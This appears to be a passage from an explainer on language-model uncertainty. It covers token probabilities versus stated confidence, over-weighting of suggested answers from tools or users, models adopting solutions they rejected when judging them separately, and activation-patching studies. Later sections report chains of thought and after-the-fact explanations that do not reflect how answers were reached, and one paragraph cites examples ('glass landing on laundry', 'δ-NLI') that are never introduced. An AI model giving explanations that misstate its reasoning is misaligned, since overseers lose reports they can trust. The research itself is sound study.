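A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token. Researchers with access to these probabilities can read the one the model gives to "yes" or "no" instead of asking it to state a probability. The probability they read can differ greatly from the one the model states.

Li and colleagues compared the probability Llama 3.1 8B gave to the token for heads as the next outcome with the number of heads it said it expected in the next 100 tosses. When a list of 64 tosses changed from 25% heads to 75%, the token probability rose by about 37 percentage points, but the stated expectation rose by only 1. When the prompt instead told the model the coin's probability of heads, the stated expectation followed that probability almost exactly, while the token probability hardly moved. The gap in the list test narrowed when the model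 was asked for the probability of heads on the next toss instead of a count, and some larger models' stated estimates followed the lists much more closely.

*Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (2024) found a similar disagreement. Models usually chose the correct probability in multiple-choice questions about coins, but when they had to complete an equivalent text, their token probabilities often favored an unlikely outcome.

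Researchers disagree about whether a model's stated confidence or its token probabilities better indicate whether an answer is right. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), a review by Steyvers and Peters found that stated confidence is less reliable and more often too high. But *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one study in which stated confidence was better calibrated and another in which token probabilities were better for less common questions. It also found that which measure does better can depend on how they are compared, even for the same answers.

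A token probability partly reflects how likely a particular wording is, so it isn't necessarily a model's "real" belief either. If a model has just written "so the answer is probably yes", it may give "yes" a token probability near 100% even if the evidence justifies only 70%.

### When someone suggests an answer

Models may also have to combine their own estimate with an answer from elsewhere. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to calculate 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and receives 137 from a faulty calculator. Checking the last digit would rule out 138 but not 137, so the model has to decide whether to trust the calculator or redo the sum.

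The researchers describe the effect of such a suggestion with a formula. In its simplest form, it compares the odds of the suggested answer against another answer before and after the suggestion:

new odds = (old odds)ʷ × push

The push is how strongly the suggestion favors its own answer. The exponent w is how much the model relies on its original odds. Under Bayes' rule, w is 1 and the push is the likelihood ratio. If w is less than 1, the model gives its original odds too little weight.

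Suppose a model initially assigns 127 nine times the probability of 137, and the calculator's report multiplies the odds of 137 by 6. With w = 1, the odds of 137 rise from 1/9 to 6/9, so 127 is still the more probable answer. With w = 0.5, the initial odds count as 1/3 instead of 1/9, and the report raises them to 2, so the model's answer changes to 137.

Kawada and Kellis tested 12 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the nine they used for their main arithmetic experiments, w was between 0.20 and 0.65. Every model relied less on its original odds when the suggestion appeared to come from a tool than when it appeared to come from a user. This resembles Kumaran and colleagues' finding that Gemma overreacted to disagreement when it could not see its earlier answer. A low w can be reasonable, because a model whose quick answers are overconfident should discount them. The formula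 is approximate, because suggestions also changed the odds between answers they did not mention.

Models were especially likely to accept their own typical mistakes. Gemma 4 31B adopted a wrong answer 65% of the time if it was the one the model most often gave on its own, but 6% of the time if it was a different, comparable wrong answer. Two systems that tend to make the same mistakes may therefore confirm each other's errors.

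### Rejecting an answer and using it anyway

Kawada and Kellis tested models on logic puzzles that require marking each variable true or false so that a list of conditions holds. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only requires going through the list. In separate trials, they asked each model to judge a suggested solution and to solve the puzzle with the same suggestion in the prompt. Of the suggestions a model judged invalid, it gave 93% to 100% as its own answer when solving the puzzle. Qwen3-32B rejected all 2,287 invalid suggestions when it judged them and could write out its working, but it gave every one of them as its answer when solving the puzzles.

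This does not mean that the models knowingly gave answers they had rejected, because they made those judgments in separate conversations, where they could check the conditions one by one. When they had to judge a whole solution in one word, 10 of the 12 models did no better than chance, so a model that accepted an invalid solution may not have checked it.

Other experiments support that explanation for at least one model. In physics and molecular biology problems where the models could write up to 4,096 tokens before answering, 10 of the 12 typically used no more than 33. Gemma 4 31B wrote more. It adopted wrong suggestions 93% of the time when it had to answer at once, 45% when its working was short, and 21% when its working was long. Wrong answers that models had rejected in a separate check still often influenced them in these problems, at rates from 42% to 99%.

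### Tracing a suggestion through the network

To find out how a suggestion affects the answer, Kawada and Kellis changed the internal activity of several models. In one method, patching, they ran a model with two different suggestions and copied its activity at one point from the first run into the second. If the answer shifts, that activity helps to determine it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the suggestion's influence was at the position of the suggested number in the early layers, and at the position where the model was about to write its answer in the later layers. The second position became more important than the first about 79% of the way through the network, compared with 81% in Qwen3-8B.

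The researchers also blocked Llama's attention to the suggested number in some of its later layers. This cut the probability of its typical wrong answer to about a quarter, while blocking attention to unrelated parts of the question had almost no effect. When the prompt presented the number as the answer to a different problem, Llama adopted it 33% of the time instead of 86%, so it was not just copying any number in the prompt.

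Another experiment tested whether information inside a model affects its decisions. The researchers could tell from the internal activity of both Llama 3.1 8B and the small Gemma 4 E4B whether a suggestion had the correct last digit. They then strengthened or weakened the pattern that carried this information. Gemma's rate of accepting suggestions rose from 37% to 53% over the range they tried, while Llama's hardly changed.

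The evidence in these experiments is a suggested answer, which a model can simply copy, whereas a fact such as the glass landing on laundry has to be interpreted before it affects the conclusion. How much weight a suggestion deserves also depends on how reliable its source is. Models might therefore process ordinary facts by a different path from the one the researchers traced. As in the last-digit experiment, a network could also represent that an update is a weakener without using this to reach its verdict. Researchers could test this by changing a model's internal activity while it reads δ-NLI updates.

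### Does written reasoning determine the verdict?

Smolin and Wilder tested whether a written chain of thought produces a model's verdict or only accompanies a verdict reached in some other way. For each case, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each write five separate pieces of reasoning without stating a probability, then collected five probabilities after each piece. For a given model and case, about half of the variation in the probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Since the model and the case stayed the same, the text must have made this difference, but its general tone could have had this effect rather than the reasons it gave.

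In the coin experiments, Li and colleagues found 183 cases in which Qwen3.8-27B had miscounted in a way that should change its answer. In 179 of them, the answer followed the written count. The model probably used the count it had written, though an internal miscount could have produced both the written count and the answer. Changing the count in the text and letting the model continue would rule this out.

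Explanations given after an answer deserve less trust. Kawada and Kellis asked Llama 3.1 8B whether a suggested number was correct, once before it solved the problem and once afterwards. Beforehand, it called the suggestion correct in 58 of 60 problems, but it adopted only 28. Afterwards, it called 29 correct. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity so that it adopted none of the suggestions, its judgments beforehand stayed the same, but it called all 60 suggestions incorrect afterwards.

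They also used a method called the J-lens to separate the activity most closely tied to words the model might say from the rest. Replacing the word-related part left Llama's answers unchanged, while replacing the rest changed them as much as replacing everything. But the result depends on how the activity is divided, because with another common method the word-related part accounted for about three quarters of the effect. So the experiment does not show that a model's reasons for an answer cannot be put into words.
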